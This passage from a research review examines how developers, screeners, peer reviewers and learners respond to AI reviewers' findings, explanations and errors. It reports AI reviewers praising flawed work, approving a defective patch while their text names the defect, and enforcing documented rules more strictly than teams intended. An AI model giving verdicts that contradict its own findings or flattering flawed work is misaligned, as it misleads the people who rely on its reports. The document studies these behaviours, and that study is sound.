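| The drawback is an acceptable trade-off | 19 |
| The code already deals with the problem | 12 |
| The comment has little value | 11 |

Developers rejected many comments that described the code's behaviour accurately but were wrong to call it a problem. In one project, an AI reviewer objected that an alert was slow to disappear, and the developer replied that this was intended. In another, the team had discussed how to handle missing values and preferred the program to stop with an error. A reviewer can't learn of such a decision from the changed lines if the team never wrote it down.

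*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in a controlled test of AI code reviewers. Reviewers that rejected a correct change were mostly objecting to behaviour that the project's official fix also had. Of the 232 rejections, right or wrong, 216 showed an input and its output, or a command and its result. Like a failing test, such a demonstration can show what the code does without showing that anyone wants it to do something else.

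Incorrect comments were usually simple misreadings. One AI reviewer flagged the grammar of a message that already used the correct singular form. Another warned that a change had removed Java setup steps that had never been there. Developers also rejected warnings about problems the code already handled, with one replying, "4 lines above is the check." In the exchange that gave the paper its title, the developer gave no reason for rejecting the comment and replied only that Copilot was drunk and should go home.

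The developers' verdicts are not always reliable either, because they were often defending their own code and "this is intentional" is an easy way to end a discussion. To judge whether a comment was a false alarm, someone would have to ask whether the intended behaviour was sensible.

Experienced developers gave this reason more often. Excluding comments they accepted, the most active contributors to each project said that the code was intentional in 35% of their threads, compared with 25% for other contributors. (The paper's table shows that the experienced group wrote 72% of the replies that gave this reason, but its summary states that they rejected over 72% of comments for this reason.) Experienced developers may know more about past decisions, or feel more confident in overruling a tool. Sun and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. Developers acted on 16% of the older tools' specific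 suggestions when the author had made at most 124 earlier changes to the project, and on 3% when the author had made more than about 1,000.

### Complaints, and how teams correct their reviewers

Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at the same company in July and August 2026. About 960 to 1,200 of them answered each question about problems with AI review. The table shows the share who encountered each problem in about half of cases or more.

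| Problem | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Comments did not catch every important issue | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

A review that found nine important issues and missed a tenth would count toward the 54%, so the figure does not mean that most reviews were useless. But developers notice missed problems as well as noise, so they can see the downside of reporting fewer findings to avoid false alarms, as OpenAI's rule does. Many teams try to make the findings fit the project better. Of those surveyed, 55% had used instructions specific to a team or repository, or seen others use them, and 46% had given the reviewer access to more code or documentation, or seen others do so.

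A quarter of the developers also used the results of past reviews to correct the AI reviewer. Someone sorts its comments into useful and useless ones, then changes its instructions to make the same mistakes less likely. This could prevent many of the AI's objections to intentional design choices. For example, a team that wants its program to stop when a value is missing can write that down once as a rule, and the AI reviewer can apply it to every later change. One interviewee said that reviews were improving because people kept adjusting the instructions.

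Written corrections don't always work. About 17% of developers said an AI reviewer repeated a mistake at least half the time, even after instructions to avoid it. One interviewee complained that agents enforced documented decisions more strictly than the team had intended.

Other teams made AI comments less work to handle. Some told the AI reviewer to write shorter comments, and one developer used a tool that presented comments one at a time to approve, reject, skip or discuss. Another let an AI reviewer post comments automatically until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and passes on only the comments worth sharing. More than half of the developers said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful AI comments, and 51% had endorsed or expanded on useful ones. When someone endorses a comment, the code's author knows that a person has considered the finding.

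Nearly nine in ten also said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, but the survey didn't ask how often or how thoroughly. The result therefore doesn't show that these developers check more carefully than the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most of whom never opened a source. In the survey, 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

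### What reviewers ask to see

Studies of how people review code that AI has *written* give some idea of the evidence they want from an AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. For human work, 41.0% said that tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them that they had verified a change, compared with only 23.8% for AI work. For AI work, 55.2% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human work.

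These reviewers were more likely to run or inspect tests when an AI had written the code (65.0% compared with 52.1%), but less likely to treat passing tests as sufficient. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." This caution makes sense when the same system has written both the code and its tests, and also when an AI reviewer writes a test to support its own finding.

If they could not settle a remaining doubt in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, more than twice the share who would block a human one. When asked which information would help them most at the start, they chose the following for AI-written changes:

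| Information supplied with the change | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| What the change is meant to do, and its constraints | 47.7% |
| A minimal reproduction or a test written first | 37.7% |
| Which parts AI generated and which a person edited | 35.6% |
| A statement by someone who can explain and maintain the change | 33.9% |

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly found that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions without further explanation, even after the automated checks had passed. This is another reason to doubt that explanations put developers off. A useful review comment might state the expected behaviour, the source of that expectation and who has confirmed it.

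In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) invited 17 practitioners to design their own tool for reviewing large AI-written changes. The participants wanted to start with an overview, then look at one file at a time, with risky files and lines marked. In their sketches, a line counted as risky if people had rarely changed it before. At the most detailed level, the tool would divide the change into the smallest pieces that still worked on their own. The participants also wanted an AI "judge" to mark possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.

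In a follow-up survey of 43 people, 63% expected such a tool to reduce their effort. They had only watched a video of a prototype, so the result is evidence of what reviewers like, and preferences have been a poor guide to accuracy in other studies. The researchers acknowledge as a weakness that the judge's verdicts also come from a language model. A mistaken green light is easy to miss because, unlike a red or yellow one, it tells people they can look less closely.

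### Silence, summaries and praise

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested how much readers can infer when an AI reviewer raises no objection. The study looked at changes to instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where teams also record corrections for their AI reviewers. A mistake in such a file can affect everything an agent does in the project, but no compiler or test can check whether a rule is sensible.

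The researchers gave three AI reviewers 446 past changes along with the full repositories, and checked how many of 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers the AI reviewers also raised. OpenCode found 3.9% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. In 347 of the 446 changes, none of the three raised any of the human reviewers' concerns. The AI reviewers were particularly bad at raising concerns about whether a rule was necessary or belonged in the file.

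A match required the same concern in the same direction, and the AI reviewers got no credit for valid concerns that people had missed. A second human reviewer might also have raised different points. The percentages are therefore not a general measure of skill, and they don't apply to ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools find 20% to 32% of the known problems in code, and another in which the best tool scores 73% to 77%.

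How much a reader can infer from an AI reviewer's silence depends on its recall for that kind of problem. Suppose 40% of changes contain a certain kind of problem and the reviewer catches 75% of such problems. Ignoring false alarms, if it raises none, the chance that the change contains one falls from 40% to 14%. With a recall of 25%, the chance falls to 33%, and with 4%, only to 39%. A reader could reasonably take some comfort when the reviewer reports no broken links, but almost none when it doesn't question whether a rule should exist.

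A long review can also contain no judgement. In Yang and colleagues' sample of real pull requests, 39.5% of AI comments on instruction files only summarised the change. Such a summary may help readers navigate the change, but it is not an approval. Human reviews have a similar problem, since 18.9% of human comments were approvals without any discussion.

Some AI reviews even praised the flaw. In a Microsoft Azure project, a human reviewer had noticed that an instruction file referred to a directory that did not exist, but OpenCode listed the folder structure among the file's strengths. In another case, an author had decided to concentrate on Python 3.12 and leave GPUs for later, and Codex recommended the opposite of both decisions.

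Yang and colleagues' third example is less convincing. Codex and Claude Code both told an author to replace Java 21 with Java 25, which they called the latest version with long-term support. The paper describes this as an invented fact, but Java 25 did become a long-term support version in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have applied later knowledge to an older change. These examples are illustrations that the researchers checked by hand, and do not show how often AI reviewers praise flawed work.

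An AI reviewer can approve a patch even when its own review names the defect. *More Effort or a Different Model?* tested AI reviewers on patches that looked right but were wrong. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, accepted 28 of these patches at one setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Haiku may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the task, though the study did not check this. A developer who read only the verdict in those 16 reviews would have missed the warning in the text.

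Praise can be right or wrong like any other finding. A developer can easily check "Correct folder structure" by listing the folders, but "Looks good" is too vague to check and doesn't show which problems the AI looked for. An approval would be more useful if it listed what the AI had tested or compared, because a person could then focus on the rest.

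## What people do with AI assessments of papers and proposals

An AI's assessment of a paper or proposal is harder to check than its comments on code. Running the program can settle many disputes over code, but no comparable test settles whether a proposal is too vague to fund or a paper too slight to publish. People who receive these assessments also tend to have a queue of other submissions waiting.

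### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a platform for social enterprises, receives hundreds of applications for its annual contests. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested AI help in the first round of its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 real proposals to decide which met a minimum standard for the next round. The researchers counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 were community screeners.

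Each person was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or that recommendation with a written rationale. Together they made 3,002 decisions, or about 63 per proposal.

People with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than people without it. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology consultancy's summary of the latest version of the study, reports that people who saw GPT-4's recommendations agreed with them about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people who did not see them. The recommendations therefore changed roughly one decision in five.

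The researchers measured errors by comparing these decisions with the views of four experts. A wrong rejection fails a proposal that the experts would have advanced, and a wrong acceptance advances one that they would have failed. According to Okoone, adding a rationale reduced wrong acceptances but increased wrong rejections. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the study's description of this increase, "substantially increasing false negatives".

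Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave more specific figures in the ESSEC Knowledge podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal that the experts rated highly, people overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation and 40% of the time if they also saw the rationale. Wrong rejections of these proposals therefore tripled, from 20% to 60%, when people saw the rationale. The difference is large, but it can involve only some of the 48 proposals, and one unusually persuasive rationale could account for a good part of it.

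The conclusions have changed considerably since 2024, although the experiment is the same:

| Version | What the rationale did | Decisions compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Raised compliance by 12 points on subjective criteria, with no difference on objective ones | No main finding |
| 2025 | Raised compliance | Better with or without a rationale |
| 2026 | Raised compliance, mainly with recommendations to reject | Better only without a rationale |

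The 2025 version is Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. The last row is based on *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on AI in product development that describes the 2026 revision. That paper also reports that rationales did not help people tell GPT-4's correct judgements from its incorrect ones. The rationales thus seem to have changed people's response bias, making them more willing to accept a recommendation to reject.

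The researchers also changed their account of how people used the rationales. In 2024, they tracked mouse clicks and found that people who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode the model more often, especially when they had a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of scrutiny. By 2026, they had concluded that people with rationales engaged less with the proposals and used the rationales as a substitute for checking. Both observations can be true, since people who look more closely may override the model more often even if a rationale leads fewer people to look closely.

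The 2024 version found the same effects among experts and non-experts, so a fluent argument can sway experts as well as lay readers like those who judged reasoning traces in the exam experiment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment. Written explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions, but people were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the explanations were.

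*Innovating with Generative AI* concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold rationales. Wrong rejections are especially worrying because a weak proposal that gets through will be judged again, but a strong one that fails is dropped, and nobody learns what it would have achieved.

Withholding every reason seems excessive, though. A claim that an application lacks a required budget is easy to check, and on objective criteria, rationales made no difference to how often people followed the AI. A screening tool could point out the missing budget but leave out any persuasive paragraph about whether the idea is original. The experiment did not test this compromise. *Innovating with Generative AI* also suggests having an AI write the strongest case for each proposal before anyone scores it, to offset people's tendency to give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains.

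### When the standard is expert opinion

Calling a rejection "wrong" here means only that four experts disagreed with it. In 2024, Lane and colleagues themselves contrasted creative work with tasks that have a correct answer, and noted that it can be hard to measure how good an idea is even after someone has carried it out.

Experts also disagree with one another. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where two committees independently reviewed the same 10% or so of submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

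When experts' verdicts are the standard, random errors in them make differences between displays look smaller. Suppose the experts' verdict matches a proposal's real merit 80% of the time. A screener who is right 70% of the time would agree with them on 62% of proposals (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one who is right 60% of the time would agree on 56%. A real gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. Such errors can hide a rationale's effect but would not regularly create the appearance of one.

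How strict the four experts were is a bigger problem. Anything that makes people reject more proposals will tend to increase wrong rejections and reduce wrong acceptances. If the experts would advance 30 of the 48 proposals, an extra rejection chosen at random has a 63% chance of being wrong, but if they would advance only 15, the chance is 31%. The claim that rationales cancelled the benefit of AI advice therefore depends partly on the experts' standard, although the finding that rationales made people more willing to follow recommendations to reject does not depend on it.

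Using expert opinion as the standard can also favour the AI. If GPT-4 and the experts both rate polished applications highly, people who follow GPT-4 will look accurate even when polish has little to do with merit. *Innovating with Generative AI* warns that an AI trained on a panel's past decisions will reproduce the panel's unstated preferences. It recommends training on later outcomes, such as sales or adoption, where they exist, but rejected proposals usually have none because nobody builds them.

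### AI feedback on human reviews

At ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, an AI system commented on the human reviews instead of judging the papers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that covered all 44,831 reviews. About half were eligible for feedback, which reviewers received roughly an hour after posting. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

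The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to suggest new criticisms. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the feedback one reviewer received. The reviewer had written that the submission's narrow focus made it seem unsuitable for ICLR, and the system prompted the reviewer to specify which aspects of the work did not fit. The reviewer had also complained that the submission ignored several earlier studies, and the system prompted the reviewer to specify which parts of those studies it should discuss.

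A request like this can be annoying or pointless, but it can hardly be false. Only feedback on misunderstandings had to include a claim about the paper, namely that a certain section already answered the reviewer's question. The reviewer could check that by reading the section. This design limited the harm a false alarm could do.

Thakkar and colleagues also filtered the feedback before anyone saw it. Two calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet each drafted a list of comments, and a third merged the lists. A fourth, the "critic", checked the comments for accuracy and clarity and removed any that were superficial or nitpicking. A fifth put the rest into a standard format. The result then had to pass four automated tests of whether the feedback was constructive, addressed the reviewer, added something to the review, and had the right format. If it failed, the system started again, and after a second failure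 it posted nothing.

The tests blocked feedback on only 829 reviews, and the system classified another 2,692 as needing no feedback. The four tests didn't check whether comments were true, so accuracy depended on the critic, which ran on the same model as the drafters.

Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out eligible reviews that got no feedback, most of which were already well written. If those reviewers revised at the control group's rate, about 24% of the whole eligible group revised, and the difference falls from 17 percentage points to between 14 and 15.

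Thakkar and colleagues found that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions. The average review received three or four suggestions, so reviewers adopted roughly one in every five or six. Being eligible for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals.

This is better evidence than code review records, because randomisation shows that the feedback caused the extra revisions, but neither shows whether the feedback was right. The judgement that revised reviews were clearer is also based only on people who chose to revise, who may have been more conscientious to begin with. Reviewers who submitted well before the deadline revised more often than those who submitted near it.

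Chen and colleagues surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers about AI feedback on their reviews. Reviewers generally saw the feedback as relevant but doubted that it added much of substance. They welcomed help in making their comments clearer, but resisted suggestions that seemed to challenge their authority to judge the paper. Experts who find a system useful for wording may therefore resist it much more if it tells them that their judgement is wrong.

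### How good AI criticisms of papers are now

In the most detailed comparison of human and AI reviews, by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers. *Nature* and its sister journals had published both the papers and their human reviews. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, worked from the version of each paper posted before review, along with any supplementary files and code.

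A scientist from the right subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct criticisms, and for those that were at least marginally significant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. On a composite of the three judgments, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically level with the top-rated human.

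The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but made up for it because their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. An author would therefore find both more criticisms that were wrong and more that were worth acting on in an AI review than in a top-rated human's review with the same number of criticisms.

One AI criticism is a good example of how to support a claim. Reviewing a paper on a way to speed up simulations of molecules, the AI claimed that a central calculation could break down when the training examples became too similar. It quoted the paper, the lines of code that ran the calculation without any safeguard, and a warning from the software's documentation. It also reported that the code crashed on an artificial example. But the crash doesn't show that the paper's own simulations ever came close to the conditions that cause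 this failure.

A human reviewer of the same paper asked whether the authors would recommend combining their method with a more precise but computationally demanding type of calculation, which could become an important application. That question depends on knowing what other chemists would want to do with the method, and it doesn't point to an error that someone could confirm.

The AI reviews also contained fewer criticisms, averaging 4.2 per paper compared with 8.8 for human reviews. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviews to five criticisms, which forced the AI reviewers to choose their strongest points, while the human reviewers' scores included every remark about a typo. If these averages hold for GPT-5.2 and the top-rated human, GPT-5.2 made about 2.5 good criticisms per paper (60.0% of 4.2) and the human made about 4.2 (48.2% of 8.8). The human review therefore probably had more useful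 content, even though a smaller share of its criticisms were good.

Kim and colleagues found 16 weaknesses that recurred in AI reviews but not in human ones. Three of them explained most of the incorrect criticisms. The AI reviewers did not know which methods a subfield accepts as normal, they lost track of material spread across long papers and supplements, and they exaggerated minor problems. A reader from outside the field would have trouble noticing that an AI reviewer didn't know the subfield's accepted methods. Overlooked material is easier to catch, because an author can point to the page where it appears.

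### Why agreement between AI reviewers proves little

Kim and colleagues measured an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of humans. Their results suggest that an editor would be wrong to treat a criticism as confirmed because three AI reviews make it.

The human figure of 3.1% looks surprisingly low, since the paper also reports that one human reviewer raises 25.8% of another's points. The two figures are consistent if the overlap is a share of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer. Two reviews with 8.8 criticisms each make about 77 pairs, and 3.1% of those is 2.4 matches, or about 27% of a review. On that reading, shorter reviews automatically get a higher overlap score. But two AI reviews with 4.2 criticisms each would score only about 6% if they matched as often as human reviews do, so review length doesn't explain most of the gap between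 AI and human overlap.

How much agreement is worth depends on whether reviewers repeat each other's *mistakes*. Suppose that 80% of one reviewer's criticisms are correct, and a second reviewer independently makes 25% of the same correct criticisms and 3% of the same wrong ones. A criticism that both make is then correct with probability

(0.80 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.03) = 97%

If the second reviewer shares the first one's blind spots and repeats 20% of its wrong criticisms, agreement raises the probability only from 80% to 83%, whereas in the first case it leaves the editor with little doubt.

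The overlap figures do not show how often AI reviewers repeat each other's wrong criticisms. They probably do so often, because the models share recurring weaknesses. For example, all three may object to a small sample that the subfield accepts for the technique used. Kim and colleagues warn that a panel of AI reviewers would probably narrow the range of perspectives. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no similar human counterpart, so one AI reviewer can add new criticisms to a human panel, though a second and third would add fewer.

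### Do people prefer AI reviews?

The same problem affects studies in which one AI judges another's reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 papers submitted to a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on drafts. The 134 human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of authors who answered a survey rated the ones they received as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5 judged which review was better.

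The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human reviewers'. To check whether the result came from AI models favouring AI writing, King and Worthington used an AI judge from a different company, tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and had former journal editors judge a sample. The editors also preferred the AI reviews.

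King and Worthington's result on errors is the reverse of Kim and colleagues'. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The difference in fields may too, because many of the errors in Kim and colleagues' study came from ignorance of specialised scientific methods. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, which can expose a criticism of a table that doesn't exist but may miss one that misjudges what is normal in a field.

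Other comparisons King and Worthington cite also disagree. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

The largest test under real conditions took place at AAAI-26, another major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review, which cost less than a dollar. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft.

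A survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses, each about one review. People rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three:

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | 0.67 higher |
| Raised points that people had not considered | 0.61 higher |
| Suggested better presentation | 0.54 higher |
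| Suggested better research design | 0.49 higher |
| Was thorough overall | 0.48 higher |
| Overemphasised minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Contained technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

The survey results match the view of Kim and colleagues' experts that AI reviewers find more and also get more wrong. But the respondents were a small, self-selected group. Authors sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, and they were more favourable than committee members. The AI reviews also contained no score or recommendation, and authors may find it easier to appreciate criticism from a reviewer that has not voted to reject their paper.

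The lack of a recommendation may also explain why the reviews seem to have changed few minds. Readers given a list of strengths and weaknesses still have to reach their own verdict, whereas they can simply follow a "fail". Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said that it had not. At MIT Solve, a bare recommendation moved about one decision in five. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the committee members were reporting their own reactions, while the MIT Solve figure is based on what people did. People may not notice how much a review has influenced them.

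### Authors who have to answer every point

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) argues that none of this evidence covers the situation that worries most authors. At a typical journal, authors must reply to every reviewer comment before the editor will accept the paper. Li searched for studies of AI review, with help from Claude and Gemini, and found none that tested its effects under that rule. AAAI authors could respond to the AI review but did not have to answer it point by point.

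Li also objects that many studies use AI models as judges, although the models reach similar judgments. Li adds that King and Worthington's editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether either kind of review led to a better paper.

A software developer can dismiss a bad comment in seconds, and many do, but an author has to write an answer that convinces an editor, even if the comment is trivial or wrong. Li describes an AI review with more than 30 points. At half an hour per reply, answering 30 points would take 15 hours. If 60% were worth raising, as was the case when GPT-5.2 was limited to five points, the author would still spend six hours on the other 12. The share worth raising would probably be lower in such a long list. Some authors might also run an unnecessary experiment because it seems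 safer than arguing.

Li notes that the most common criticisms of the AI reviews in the AAAI survey were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and verbosity, and developers also complain about wordy code-review comments. All three criticisms would matter more if every point required an answer.

This argument doesn't fully support Li's conclusion that expert review free of AI influence is essential. No realistic test has been done, so the size of the harm is unknown. Li also claims that authors and reviewers generally rate AI reviews as worse. One study that Li cites found this on everything except clarity and politeness, but the much larger AAAI survey mostly found the opposite. Li's objection applies only to reviews that authors must answer. Li is less concerned about AI reviews as optional second opinions, and supports automatic feedback on human reviews, such as ICLR tried.

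Much of the burden comes from the number of criticisms, which a journal can control. It could limit an AI reviewer to five, as Kim and colleagues did, or require replies only to those that an editor has endorsed. Under the second rule, authors would not have to answer obvious mistakes, but editors would have to tell good criticisms from bad ones, often in a subfield they do not know well.

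## What people learn about a subject from wrong AI output

An author who spends half an hour refuting a wrong criticism may understand the method better afterwards, but one who accepts it may believe something false and repeat the mistake in the next paper. Measuring how well people judge each finding does not detect either effect.

### Getting it right now and knowing it later

Suppose a student reports that the average income in a village is €90,000, but one millionaire has raised that figure. An AI reviewer could attach a button that replaces the average with the median, the middle income. One click would correct the report, but the student may learn nothing. The reviewer could instead point to the largest income and ask how it affects the average. Some students will get this wrong and leave the report unchanged, but those who work it out will probably recognise the same problem in a table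 of house prices.

The button can even do harm if it replaces the student's own practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who never had access to GPT-4, those with unrestricted access scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower on a later exam without AI.

To test whether people have learned to judge claims, researchers need to have them judge new claims without the AI after a delay, and compare them with a group that spent the earlier session on something else, such as practising alone (Trattner, 2026, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*). Many experiments test people only minutes after the earlier session.

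*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) measured both decisions and learning, though it tested learning without a delay. People chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up three times: once before any help, once with help from a simulated AI that was always right, and once afterwards. In the table, 0 means no improvement over the first question and 1 means the largest improvement possible. The last column covers facts for which people had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right.

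| Help from the AI | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after people gave their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs improved decisions, but only the explanation on its own led people to learn more than they did with no AI. People who read that avocados are high in fat, with no recommendation, still had to work out which meal to choose. Answering first did not have this benefit, perhaps because people then accepted or rejected the AI's answer without thinking about the reason. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the explanation is false. Someone who has to reason from a false fact might learn it equally well.

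### Mistakes that a teacher has marked

Teachers sometimes use mistakes deliberately, in *incorrect worked examples*. A learner might see this solution, with a label saying that it is wrong:

3x + 6 = 12

3x = 18

x = 6

The learner finds the faulty line, explains the fault and writes a correct version. Here the second line adds 6 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it. The correct line is 3x = 6, so x is 2. The explanation matters because it connects the mistake to a rule (do the same thing to both sides) that applies to other equations.

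*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, by Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, summarises research in which students who corrected wrong solutions gained a deeper understanding than those who studied only correct ones. It cites Booth and colleagues (2013), who had algebra students explain correct and incorrect examples alongside ordinary practice. The incorrect examples seemed especially useful for understanding concepts. But learners need some knowledge to benefit. In a 2007 study of probability problems, Große and Renkl found that adding incorrect solutions helped learners who already knew a fair amount to solve unfamiliar problems, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions alone.

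In all these lessons, a teacher has already found the error and knows the right answer. A wrong finding from an AI reviewer, however, looks like any other finding. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) considers the argument that a tutor's mistake could still be useful, because a student who catches it learns to think critically. But the paper treats most false feedback as undesirable. The strength of the argument depends largely on how often students catch the mistake.

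### How often learners catch an unmarked error

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and whose answers sometimes contained a planted error. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with an online textbook, a search engine and the chatbot, which they could use as they liked. A button under every answer let them report a problem, and they earned a small bonus for doing so.

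Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News account from the Stevens Institute of Technology, where Li works. They averaged 25% to 30% accuracy on the practice problems when they encountered errors, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

Some people may have noticed an error without pressing the button. People could also still use the chatbot during the practice session, so part of the gap in practice scores may come from copying wrong answers that they would not have remembered the next day. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and learners' belief in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so its causal conclusions are less secure than those of a fully randomised trial.

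If the 15% figure is roughly right, unmarked errors are a bad way to teach. Learners miss 85 errors for every 15 they catch, so the errors would help overall only if catching one did nearly six times as much good as missing one does harm.

Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That works for people who know the subject, but novices with no beliefs about it, or wrong ones, will see no conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. People who trusted it less were more likely to report errors correctly. Errors lowered accuracy more among women and learners with less prior knowledge. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Li suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students know the basics.

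*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports two changes the same team then tried to the chatbot's style. One version expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Constant doubt, like a confidence score that never varies, doesn't show which answers are wrong. The researchers conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need some other reason to stay engaged.

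The second version gave shorter answers, which helped learners detect errors involving a logical fallacy but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. That makes sense, because a reader can find a fallacy by following the argument, and a short argument is easier to follow. A false fact is no easier to recognise in a short answer if the reader never looks it up.

### Feedback that was always wrong

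*When LLMs Hallucinate*, a study by researchers in Berkeley and Kiel, seems at first to contradict these results. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback from a language model that was never wrong, wrong half of the time, or always wrong.

Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved significantly more than those who got no feedback. Learners whose feedback was half wrong showed no significant advantage. Those whose feedback was always wrong spent more time on the task and were more confused than those who got none. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

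If that is what happened, people soon learn to distrust feedback that is wrong every time, which is almost as useful as having its errors marked. Users of a reviewer that is wrong one time in five don't get that warning, so they are more like the half-wrong group or the statistics learners.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each lesson used the same two questions before and after, so people may have remembered them. The half-wrong group didn't improve significantly, but that doesn't prove it learned less than the always-wrong group. The published summary is also inconsistent, stating in one place that learners found the always-wrong feedback most useful and in another that usefulness declined as errors increased.

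### Warning people that an AI can err

Many chatbots display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Nagashima and colleagues tested a similar warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised solving pairs of equations with a tutoring program. A cartoon fox gave them hints. Some students saw a pop-up warning that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The rest saw only a request to read the fox's messages carefully.

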